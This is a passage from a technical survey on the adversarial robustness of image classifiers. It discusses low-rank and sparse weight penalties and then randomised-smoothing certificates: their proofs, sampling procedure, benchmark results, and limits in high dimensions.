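If the inequality is reversed, the projection can make a classifier less robust to ℓ∞ attacks. Suppose w = (1, 0) and the data lie on a line at 22.5° to the first axis. The projection of w onto this line, Qw, is about (0.854, 0.354). The ℓ2 norm falls from 1 to 0.924, but the effective sparsity rises from 1 to 1.307 and the ℓ1 norm from 1 to 1.207. An example at distance 1 along the line has a margin of 0.924 under either classifier. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.8 reduces this to 0.124 for w and to −0.042 for Qw, so the projection makes a safe example vulnerable. The condition is unnecessary for ℓ2 attacks, since the projection never increases the ℓ2 norm.

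Langenberg and colleagues then point out that a linear network can carry out the projection in its first layer, which would give that layer low rank. This motivates a nuclear-norm penalty, but the penalty differs from the projection in two ways. First, the projection keeps exactly the directions in which the data vary, while the penalty keeps whichever directions reduce the training loss by more than they increase the penalty. Second, every non-zero singular value of a projection equals 1, so it can never amplify a perturbation, whereas a low-rank matrix produced by a penalty can have singular values above 1.

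### Evidence that low rank helps

To see whether robust networks have low-rank weights, Langenberg and colleagues trained networks normally, then trained them further on attacked images, with ε = 0.05 in ℓ∞. They measured the effective rank of each weight matrix, which is its nuclear norm divided by its Frobenius norm. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor does not change this ratio. It is 1 for a rank-one matrix and √20 ≈ 4.5 for a matrix with 20 equal singular values.

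In a network with five hidden layers of 20 units that classified MNIST digits, adversarial training lowered the effective rank and effective sparsity of some weight matrices, most visibly in the first layer. In a convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, it made the weights of the first two convolutional layers much sparser but lowered the effective rank only slightly, in the second layer.

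The pattern may not extend to larger networks. Wen and colleagues found that singular values were more equal at larger attack budgets, which means the effective rank was higher. However, they compared attack budgets with one another and did not compare adversarial training with ordinary training.

Langenberg and colleagues also tested whether penalising the nuclear norm and the ℓ1 norm of the weights makes networks more robust without adversarial training. In ordinary networks, nearly all correctly classified test images changed label under attack. The penalties reduced this share substantially in both networks, and for Fashion-MNIST it fell further as they raised the nuclear-norm penalty while holding the ℓ1 penalty fixed. Adversarial training still protected better.

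| Data | Training | Clean test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 95.08 |
| MNIST | Adversarial (PGD) | 96.89 |
| MNIST | ℓ1 penalty of 0.01 | 95.27 |
| MNIST | Nuclear-norm penalty of 0.01 | 96.81 |
| MNIST | ℓ1 penalty of 0.01, nuclear-norm penalty of 0.03 | 93.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 90.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial (PGD) | 86.40 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ℓ1 penalty of 0.01 | 89.17 |
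| Fashion-MNIST | ℓ1 penalty of 0.01, nuclear-norm penalty of 0.05 | 86.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ℓ1 penalty of 0.01, nuclear-norm penalty of 0.5 | 83.99 |

On Fashion-MNIST, a network trained with a nuclear-norm penalty of 0.05 had about the same clean accuracy as an adversarially trained network but was less robust. At the strongest penalty, clean accuracy was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary training. The robustness measure doesn't reflect this loss because it excludes images that the network already misclassifies.

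The improvement is also hard to attribute to low rank specifically. An ℓ1 penalty on the first layer alone made that layer sparser, lowered its effective rank, and made the MNIST network more robust. But smaller ℓ1 norms directly help against ℓ∞ attacks, whatever the rank. Langenberg and colleagues also tried penalizing the ℓ1 norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which lowered the effective rank of the first three layers. Combining this penalty with the ℓ1 penalty on the first layer made the MNIST network more robust than penalties on the first layer alone did.

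Finally, Langenberg and colleagues do not describe a control for the overall size of the weights. Both penalties shrink the weights and change their structure, so smaller weights could account for some or all of the gain.

### Shrinking and concentrating

The nuclear norm N, the Frobenius norm F and the spectral norm s₁ of any matrix satisfy

F²/N ≤ s₁ ≤ N

The left-hand inequality holds because the singular values are all at most s₁, so the sum of their squares is at most s₁ times their sum. If training can shrink the whole matrix, driving N towards zero also drives s₁ towards zero. But if F stays fixed, lowering N raises the minimum possible value of s₁.

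The table shows this for matrices with 100 singular values.

| Singular values | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal to 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 25 equal to 0.2, the rest zero | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 4 equal to 0.5, the rest zero | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 equal to 1, the rest zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 equal to 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The fourth and last rows both have a nuclear norm of 1, a tenth of the first row's. Compared with the first row, the layer's sensitivity in its worst direction is ten times higher in the fourth row and ten times lower in the last. Reducing the nuclear norm to 1 is therefore compatible with a hundredfold range of sensitivities.

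The nuclear-norm penalty shrinks a weight matrix's singular values and concentrates their total in the largest ones. Each step subtracts about the same amount from every singular value, stopping at zero, whereas weight decay leaves their proportions unchanged. Subtracting 0.1 from the singular values (1, 0.5, 0.1) gives (0.9, 0.4, 0), which lowers the spectral norm by 10%. Rescaling the result to the original Frobenius norm gives about (1.03, 0.46, 0), which makes the spectral norm 3% higher than it was originally. Training can do some of this rescaling, because larger scores on correctly classified images reduce the loss.

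The effect of rank on the PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks also depends on which norm is held fixed. The complexity term in these bounds multiplies the product of the layers' squared spectral norms by the sum of their ratios F²/s₁², where F is a layer's Frobenius norm and s₁ is its spectral norm. In a network of ten layers with 100 singular values each, replacing matrices whose singular values are all equal with rank-one matrices divides this term by 100 if every spectral norm is fixed at 1, but multiplies it by 10¹⁸ if every Frobenius norm is fixed at 1.

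### Evidence that low rank hurts

Barsbey and colleagues prove bounds that express this concentration more generally. Suppose that the k largest of a matrix's h singular values account for all but a share t of its nuclear norm. Then

s₁ ≥ F√((1 − ht²)/k)

With h = 100, k = 4, t = 0.05 and F = 1, the spectral norm is at least 0.43, compared with 0.1 for a flat spectrum. The paper's main theorem instead gives an upper bound, which also rises as the matrix becomes more compressible. This is weaker evidence because a higher upper bound doesn't mean the spectral norm itself has risen. For a rank-one matrix with h = 100 and F = 1, the upper bound is 10, although the spectral norm can't exceed 1.

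One experiment tested the effect of concentrating the singular values on its own, using a network with one hidden layer of 400 units trained on MNIST. Training penalised the nuclear norm of the first layer's weights and reset their Frobenius norm at every step. As the penalty increased, the singular values became more concentrated and the network tolerated heavier pruning without losing clean accuracy, but its accuracy under attack fell sharply.

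| | Langenberg and colleagues, MNIST | Langenberg and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | Barsbey and colleagues, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Five hidden layers of 20 units | Two convolutional and two dense layers | One hidden layer of 400 units |
| Nuclear-norm penalty on | First layer | Second convolutional layer | First layer |
| ℓ1 penalty | In some runs | In every penalised run | None |
| Overall weight size | No control described | No control described | Frobenius norm fixed |
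| Attack norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
| Robustness with the penalty | Higher | Higher | Much lower |

The experiments also differ in how they measure robustness. Barsbey and colleagues reported accuracy under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, so we can't attribute the whole disagreement to weight scale. All three runs measured robustness only on test images, so they don't show whether the penalty narrows the robust generalisation gap, as the capacity argument predicts.

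One objection to fixing the Frobenius norm is that it removes the benefit a penalty would normally bring. Concentrating a matrix of fixed Frobenius norm must raise the smallest spectral norm it can have, but this doesn't guarantee the result. The clean image might also lie along the strongest directions, and the layer would then amplify signal and attack alike. Barsbey and colleagues checked this by comparing the size of the change an attack caused in the hidden layer with the size of the clean image's own representation. This ratio rose with the penalty, so the attack's effect grew relative to the signal.

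They also measured how attacks on 100 images lined up with the first layer's 20 strongest directions, in networks of the same width on CIFAR-10. Attacks on an unpenalised network used all 20 directions, while attacks on a strongly penalised one relied on a few. On one image, PGD had settled on the strongest direction by its sixth step. An attack that could only query the network's outputs also found the weak directions, but it needed about 200 steps.

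Results were similar in larger networks. Nuclear norms required too much computation at that size, so Barsbey and colleagues imposed low rank directly by writing each weight matrix as a product of two thinner ones. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as the rank fell, both in a fully connected network with a fixed Frobenius norm and in ResNet18, a residual network trained with ordinary weight decay. The ResNet18 result suggests that the harm does not depend on artificially fixing the norm. In both cases robust accuracy also fell as a share of clean accuracy, so lower clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the drop. Adversarial training made all the networks more robust, but the low-rank ones remained less robust than the others.

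The figures in their tables are for a related penalty, the group lasso, which concentrates a layer's weights in a few units instead of a few singular directions. They fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, to read house numbers in street photographs. Raising the penalty from zero to its strongest setting lowered clean accuracy only from 88.9% to 87.5%, but it lowered robust accuracy from 38.4% to 8.3%.

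The group lasso results also offer the most useful clue to why the experiments disagree. When Barsbey and colleagues did not fix the overall weight scale in ResNet18, very weak penalties slightly increased robustness, and stronger ones reduced it. They attribute the gain to smaller weights and the loss to concentration. Smaller weights may also explain the gains that Langenberg and colleagues found, although those gains continued up to a penalty strong enough to lower clean accuracy by several points.

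The ℓ1 penalty is another possible explanation. On a two-class version of MNIST, Barsbey and colleagues found that adding an ℓ1 penalty could offset the harm from concentrating weights in a few units under ℓ∞ attacks. It gave no such benefit to networks with a nuclear-norm penalty under ℓ2 attacks. In that comparison, they did not report results for Langenberg and colleagues' combination of nuclear-norm and ℓ1 penalties under ℓ∞ attacks.

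A further experiment separated the effects of size and concentration by looking for universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many images. Fixing the Frobenius norm of a fully connected network at a larger value made it more vulnerable to ordinary attacks but not to universal ones, while concentrating the weights in fewer units made it more vulnerable to both. This would be expected if concentration creates a few weak directions that all inputs share.

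### Keeping low rank without the weak directions

If the harm comes from a few dominant singular values, a network could keep a low rank and make the remaining values more equal. The usual measure of inequality is the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one. The singular values (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) have Frobenius norm 1 and condition number 9. Replacing them with four values of 0.5 keeps the rank and the Frobenius norm but lowers the condition number to 1 and the spectral norm from 0.9 to 0.5.

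Savostianova, Zangrando and colleagues (2023), in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, found that low-rank training tended to make networks less robust and attributed this to singular values that grew very large. Their algorithm keeps each weight matrix low-rank and close to a matrix with equal singular values. They report better robustness than ordinary low-rank training without a loss of clean accuracy. The resulting layers resemble the projection in Langenberg and colleagues' theorem, which also discards some directions and treats the rest equally.

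*Lipschitz constant meets condition number* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in pruned networks. Pruning sets individual weights to zero, and heavy pruning tends to raise the condition number. According to Barsbey and colleagues' summary of the findings, moderate sparsity can make a network more robust, but too much makes it fragile again. Feng and colleagues therefore combine a sparsity penalty with a penalty on the condition number.

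A low condition number is not enough by itself, because equal singular values can all be large, so their scale must also be limited. Equalising the singular values only partly offsets the increase in spectral norm that low rank causes at a fixed Frobenius norm. With a Frobenius norm of 1, four equal singular values give a spectral norm of 0.5, five times the 0.1 given by 100 equal values.

Other remedies act on the connections between layers instead of on individual layers. Barsbey and colleagues penalised the overlap between each layer's strongest output directions and the next layer's strongest input directions, and compressible networks became more robust. They also found that two existing pruning methods designed to preserve robustness produced layers with smaller worst-case amplification in ℓ∞ than the baselines, although neither method explicitly controls it.

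## How does randomised smoothing guarantee stable predictions?

Weight penalties are meant to make a network less sensitive by changing the network itself. Randomised smoothing instead takes a trained network and predicts the class it outputs most often on noisy copies of the input. Averaging over the noise limits how quickly each class's share of the outputs can change as the input moves. If one class has a large lead, the prediction is therefore guaranteed to stay the same within some distance of the input, called the certified radius.

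### The certificate

Let f be the base classifier, which can be any function that assigns a class to every input. Let z be random noise whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + z) = c) is highest

The most likely class, A, has probability p_A, and the runner-up, B, has probability p_B. If p_A = 0.9, the base classifier assigns class A to nine out of ten noisy copies.

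The certificate also uses the function Φ, where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹(p), is the value below which the variable falls with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed prediction stays the same under every perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is below

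R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, that is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Two earlier groups had proved guarantees of this kind, but with smaller radii. (Other certificates compare the noise before and after an attack using Rényi or f-divergences.)

### The hardest base classifier

To prove the two-class case, suppose an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. The votes now come from noise centred on x + δ. We know only that f returns A on 90% of the noise around x, so we have to allow for the worst possible arrangement of the other 10%.

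The worst-case base classifier assigns B where the move increases the density of noisy copies by the largest factor. At a point v, the density after the move divided by the density before is proportional to exp(⟨δ, v⟩/σ²), which depends only on how far v lies in the direction of δ. The worst-case classifier therefore assigns B to the 10% of the noise that lies farthest in that direction and A to the rest, so A occupies a half-space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics about the best test for telling two distributions apart.

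The boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, which is 0.64 in the example. Moving the input towards it by ‖δ‖₂ reduces the probability of A to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

An attack of length 0.3 can reduce A's share of the vote from 90% to 75% at worst, and one of length 0.64 can reduce it to 50%. Class A keeps its majority while ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With more than two classes, the worst case lowers A's share and raises B's at the same time, so the general formula averages two terms. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.7 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.45. If we know only that p_B is at most 0.3, the radius is 0.26.

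No proof that uses only p_A and p_B can give a larger radius, because the half-space classifier changes its prediction just beyond R. But a particular network may be much more robust than its certificate shows. Suppose the input is a single number, σ = 1, and f returns B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, A gets 54% of the vote, so the certified radius is 0.1. However, B never gets more than 46% at any input, so no attack of any size can change the smoothed prediction.

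Smoothing does not make a two-class linear classifier more robust. The noise is equally likely to push the score up or down, so the majority vote always agrees with the original prediction. The certificate is exact because R equals the distance to the decision boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier for 3s and 7s, for example, would be as vulnerable after smoothing as before.

### Smoothing as a limit on sensitivity

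In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) derive the same radius from a Lipschitz constant. Let p(x) be the probability that f returns a given class on a noisy copy of x. They show that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ in ℓ2 for any f.

The proof again relies on a half-space. Let h be 1 where f returns the class and 0 elsewhere. The slope of p in a unit direction u is

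E[h(x + z)⟨z, u⟩]/σ²

For a given value of p, the slope is largest when h is 1 on exactly the part of the noise that lies farthest along u. It is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the Gaussian density, the derivative of Φ. Applying Φ⁻¹ to p divides the slope by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) is at most 1/σ.

An attack of length ‖δ‖₂ can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount. The two values cannot meet until ‖δ‖₂ reaches R. This is the earlier argument that a margin above 2Lε keeps a prediction safe, with Φ⁻¹(p) as the score and L = 1/σ.

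Rescaling by Φ⁻¹ matters because the probability changes fastest near 0.5, where its slope can be as high as 0.4/σ, and much more slowly near 0 or 1. Using 0.4/σ everywhere would reduce the radius for σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9 from 0.64 to 0.50. A unanimous vote would get a radius of only 0.63, even though no attack could overturn it.

The only assumption about f is that it is measurable, meaning that the probabilities exist. There is no limit on how abruptly its predictions can change between classes. The bound also limits the adversarial robustness gap of a classifier that answers with a single noisy prediction, if the attacker must choose the perturbation before seeing the noise. The probability of an error on any example then rises by at most 0.4ε/σ, so the gap is at most 0.2 for ε = 0.25 and σ = 0.5.

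For the majority vote, as for any Lipschitz function, low sensitivity is useful only if the margin is also large. If p_A is 0.51 and σ is 0.5, the certified radius is only 0.013. Raising σ lowers the sensitivity further, but it also destroys more of the image, so the vote tends to become closer or go to the wrong class.

### Capacity remains

Smoothing limits the sensitivity of the averaged function but not the capacity of the base network. Suppose 50,000 training images, each at least 10σ from every other, have random labels from ten classes, and f returns the label of the nearest training image. The probability that noise moves a training image closer to a given other image than to the original is at most Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. Summed over all the other images, this is below 1.5%, so at least 98.5% of the votes for each training image go to its own label. The smoothed classifier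 therefore fits every random label with a certified radius of about 2.2σ, but is right on only 10% of new images. Its robust generalisation gap for attacks within that radius is about 90 percentage points.

The limit on sensitivity does very little to restrict the smoothed classifier's capacity indirectly in high dimensions, because the value of a Lipschitz function at one point constrains it only nearby. Consider all images of CIFAR-10's size whose 3,072 values are each 0 or 1. There are 2³⁰⁷² (about 10⁹²⁵) such images, and any two are at least 1 apart in ℓ2. By the earlier argument about well-separated points, a function with Lipschitz constant 2, which smoothing with σ = 0.5 guarantees, can fit any labelling of them. Its values at 50,000 of these images therefore don't constrain its values at the others. Generalisation bounds that use only the Lipschitz constant typically shrink as slowly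 as Chu's, so halving one takes about 2ᵈ times as much data.

Smoothed functions are only some of the functions with this Lipschitz constant, so their capacity may be much lower than that of the whole class. With σ = 0.5, for instance, the noise would blur many of those 0-or-1 images into their neighbours. The example with random labels shows that smoothed functions can still fit a training set the size of CIFAR-10.

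Smoothing also has the advantage of not restricting the base network's capacity. Cohen and colleagues compared it with another defence, which trains a network to have provable guarantees. With the same small residual network, smoothing certified more CIFAR-10 images at all but the smallest radii. They attribute this to the other defence's heavy regularisation, which sets many weights to zero, whereas the smoothed classifier can use a fully expressive network. Smoothing did better still with a 110-layer base network.

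### Certifying an image

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run 100 noisy copies of the image through the base classifier and take the most common class as the guess for A.
2. Run 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many the base classifier assigns to A.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from this count, so that the bound exceeds the true p_A with probability at most 0.1%.
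4. If the bound is above 0.5, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs new noise because reusing the samples that selected class A would tend to overestimate its probability. The last step assumes that every vote not for A goes to the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues found that this is usually roughly true, but it makes the procedure abstain in some cases where the exact formula gives a positive radius. For example, it abstains when p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.1, where the exact radius is 0.26 at σ = 0.5.

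If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.897, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63, hardly less than the 0.64 for p_A = 0.9. Estimating p_A from samples reduces the radius much more when the vote is nearly unanimous. If the true probability of A is p, all 100,000 copies return A with probability p^100,000. When they do, we can rule out at 99.9% confidence only values of p for which p^100,000 is below 0.001. The lower bound is therefore 0.99993, and the certified radius is about 3.8σ. That is the most the procedure can certify, even for a base classifier that returns A for every input. With a million copies the limit rises to about 4.35σ, and doubling the original limit would take around 5 × 10¹⁴ copies.

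On a single graphics card, certification took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Predicting without a certificate is much faster. With 100 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier was right on 65% of test images and abstained on 12%. However, an attacker may be able to force abstentions within the certified radius. In the two-class example, an attack of length 0.6 can reduce A's share of the vote to 53%. A still leads, as certified, but 100 votes are too few to distinguish its lead from a tie.

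Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. A confidently wrong prediction can have a large certified radius, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier both gets right and certifies at a given radius. Brau and colleagues favour networks whose layers have known Lipschitz constants, because these can provide a certificate from a single run, without sampling. However, this approach restricts the layers, and a loose bound on the Lipschitz constant makes the certified radius smaller.

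### Why the base classifier must train on noise

The certificate holds for any base classifier, but it's useful only if the base classifier recognises noisy images. The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5, the noise typically has an ℓ2 length of about σ√d ≈ 28, over 40 times the radius of 0.64 in the example. A network trained only on clean photographs may well misclassify images this noisy. The smoothed classifier would then be consistently wrong, or the votes would be too evenly split to certify anything.

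Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base network on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ. The average cross-entropy over noisy copies is at least the cross-entropy of the averaged prediction, so minimising it raises a lower bound on the average probability that the network gives to the correct class. That average probability is a smooth stand-in for the class's share of the vote.

Salman and colleagues added adversarial training. For each training image, they searched for the perturbation that most reduces the average probability of the correct class over noisy copies, then trained the network on noisy copies of the perturbed image. Cohen and colleagues had tried a different attack, which maximises the average loss over noisy copies, without much success. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 on two noisy copies, and another gives it 0.4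 on both. The first has the higher average loss, 2.31 against 0.92, because one copy is badly wrong. But the second does more damage to the smoothed prediction, because it lowers the average probability to 0.4 rather than 0.5. Training against attacks on the smoothed classifier also gave noticeably higher certified accuracy than applying ordinary adversarial training to the base network.

### Certified accuracy in 2019

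The table shows results from both 2019 papers. For Cohen and colleagues, it gives the best noise level at each radius and the clean accuracy of the same classifier. For Salman and colleagues, it gives the best result over noise levels from 0.12 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.25 to 1.0 on ImageNet.

| Data | ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues: σ | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Salman and colleagues: certified accuracy (%) |
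|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 56 |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 1.0 | 44 | 19 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 73 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 66 | 43 | 58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 66 | 22 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 47 | 17 | 33 |

A perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel value by the full range of 255, or 1,000 values by 8 each. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet images against perturbations up to that length, using σ = 0.5. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet images. Both groups tested only 500 ImageNet images, so each of those figures is uncertain by roughly four percentage points either way.

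The choice of σ limits the radius a classifier can certify. With σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of ImageNet images at radius 1.5 but none at radius 2.0, because sampling limited the certified radius to 3.8σ, or 1.9. With σ = 1.0, they could certify larger radii, but clean accuracy fell from 57% to 44%.

The gains from adversarial training come from better classifiers, since the certification procedure was the same as Cohen and colleagues'. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues' certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy Cohen and colleagues' classifiers kept under a direct attack, so a better certificate for those classifiers could not have matched it. Pretraining on ImageNet and using extra unlabelled images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 further, to 81% at radius 0.25 and 63% at radius 0.5.

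The ℓ2 certificates also give some protection against ℓ∞ attacks. Changing each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values by at most 2/255 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length at most 0.435. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of images at that radius. (The conversion gets worse as the dimension grows.)

### Choosing the noise for each image

Later work often removes the noise before classifying. Carlini and colleagues (2023) passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and then through a standard classifier. The certificate still applies because the base classifier can be any function, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

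Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, keep this design but let σ depend on the image, since the σ that gives the largest certified radius varies a lot between images. A small perturbation could then change the chosen σ and, with it, the prediction, so they certify the choice of σ as well. A second smoothed classifier selects σ from a short list, and its certificate gives a radius within which the selection cannot change. Inside that radius, the system behaves like one with a fixed σ, so the usual certificate applies. If the choice of σ is stable up to 0.8 and the prediction up to 1.1, the final radius is 0.8. Each certificate has its own chance of failing, so Sun and colleagues allot each half of the total 0.1% failure probability.

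The table gives certified accuracies in per cent from their experiments, which used 10,000 noisy copies per certificate. The fixed-σ columns are for Carlini and colleagues' method without further training. Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin, tries several noise levels and uses the largest one that can certify the image. Both adaptive methods choose σ from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.5 and 1.0 on ImageNet, and both include extra training.

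| Data | ℓ2 radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | Multiscale | Dual smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 86.6 | 73.5 | 48.0 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 57.0 | 49.5 | 32.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 35.3 | 38.2 | 25.2 | 28.5 | 34.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.25 | 0 | 19.5 | 14.5 | 16.0 | 17.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | not reported | 64.4 | 47.8 | 55.8 | 60.6 |
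| ImageNet | 1.0 | not reported | 52.4 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | not reported | 34.8 | 29.4 | 30.8 | 33.6 |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | not reported | 0 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues report that dual smoothing improves on Multiscale by 15.6% and 20.0% in relative terms at radii 0.5 and 0.75 on CIFAR-10, or about six percentage points each. At both radii, a classifier with a well-chosen fixed σ certifies more images than dual smoothing does. On ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 is better than dual smoothing at every radius in the table up to 1.5, and a fixed σ of 1.0 is better at 2.0. The advantage of dual smoothing is that one system works reasonably well at all of these radii, though it takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. This advantage is smaller if we know in advance which attack budget matters.

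Newer base classifiers have improved certified accuracy at some radii but not others. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, the diffusion-based classifier with σ = 0.5 certifies 64.4% of images, compared with 56% for Salman and colleagues in 2019. But on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.25, the best figure in the newer table is 19.5%, compared with 33% in 2019. Using fewer noisy copies accounts for little of that difference. A more likely reason is that Salman and colleagues trained their networks against attacks on the smoothed classifier, whereas a denoiser followed by a standard classifier has no such training.

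## Where do the guarantees of randomised smoothing break down?

The Gaussian certificate is valid for any base classifier, but it gives little protection against attacks that change every pixel slightly. Certifying a larger radius also requires more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate. Most proofs of these limits assume that the certificate uses only the vote shares p_A and p_B. Several proposed fixes therefore collect more information about the base classifier or change how the noise is applied.

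### Attacks on every pixel

If an attacker changes each of d pixel values by t, the change has an ℓ2 length of t√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees robustness only to changes of up to R/√d per pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers changes of up to 4.6/255 per value. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the same radius covers only 0.66/255, which is less than the smallest step in an 8-bit image. For ℓp attacks with p above 2, the guaranteed radius is R divided by d^(1/2 − 1/p).

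Other kinds of noise don't help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) covers a broad class of noise distributions that are independent and identical across pixels. It proves that for p above 2 the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks in proportion to d^(1/p − 1/2), the same rate as converting an ℓ2 radius to ℓp.

For ℓ∞ attacks, consider a two-class base classifier that uses only the average pixel value. If each pixel's noise is independent with standard deviation σ, the average's noise has a standard deviation of only σ/√d, because independent errors mostly cancel. An attacker who adds t to every pixel moves the average by the full t. Suppose the noise is symmetric and class A gets 90% of the vote. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average noise exceeds 2.24σ/√d at most 10% of the time, so the classifier's threshold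 is at most that far from the image's average. An attack of that size gives the other class at least half of the vote. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, this limits any ℓ∞ certificate based on such noise and this vote share to 5.1/255, compared with the 2.9/255 that Gaussian noise provides.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extended the limit to any noise distribution that protects every possible base classifier. For ℓp attacks, the noise variance must grow at least in proportion to d^(1 − 2/p) for 99% of the pixels, so for ℓ∞ attacks the standard deviation must grow at least in proportion to √d. To certify the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on ImageNet with Gaussian noise, we would need an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, we can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, while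 pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually obscure the useful information in the image. Whether it does depends on what the extra pixels contain. If we enlarge an image by replacing each pixel with a 7 × 7 block of copies, d grows 49-fold and the certificate needs seven times as much noise to keep its ℓ∞ radius. But averaging each block cuts the noise by the same factor, so the classifier loses nothing. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are similar but not identical, so higher resolution probably offsets part of the extra noise. The offset is smaller when classes differ in fine detail.

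### Learning more about the base classifier

These limits come from the worst base classifier that fits the observed votes, and sampling at a second noise level can sometimes rule that classifier out. In the earlier example, the base classifier returned B only between −0.613 and 0.613. At x = 0 with σ = 1, A got 54% of the vote, the same share it would get from a classifier with a single boundary 0.1 away. With σ = 2, A's share rises to 76%, but the single-boundary classifier would give it only 52%, so that can't be the base classifier.

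*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo et al., 2022) develops this idea in general. It first shows how far a certificate based on one noise distribution can underestimate the true vote, using noise drawn uniformly from a ball around the input. Suppose the base classifier returns A everywhere except in an extremely thin cone. In 3,072 dimensions, moving the ball by a tenth of its radius leaves only about 0.6% of its volume inside the original ball. The certificate has no information about points outside the original ball, so it counts them all as B. It guarantees A only about 0.6% of the vote after the move, although the true share is still nearly 100%.

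They tested whether this matters in practice on CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise. If a certificate from a single noise distribution is as good as possible at an image, the vote share of the predicted class must fall as the ball grows. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, that share rose. The certificates for those images were therefore too pessimistic, though the test doesn't show by how much.

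Ettedgui and colleagues prove that sampling with enough different noise distributions brings the certificate as close as we like to the smoothed classifier's true robustness. The extra samples are used only to study the base classifier, so predictions and clean accuracy stay the same. However, the proof divides the space around the input into small cubes and samples each one. Halving each axis already gives 2³⁰⁷² cubes for a CIFAR-10 image. Knowing the shape of the decision boundary greatly reduces the work. For example, if the boundary is a cone with its tip at the input, two noise distributions are enough to determine its angle. We have no such description for trained networks, and finding the worst classifier consistent with the samples is a hard optimisation problem. Ettedgui and colleagues leave a working certificate to future research.

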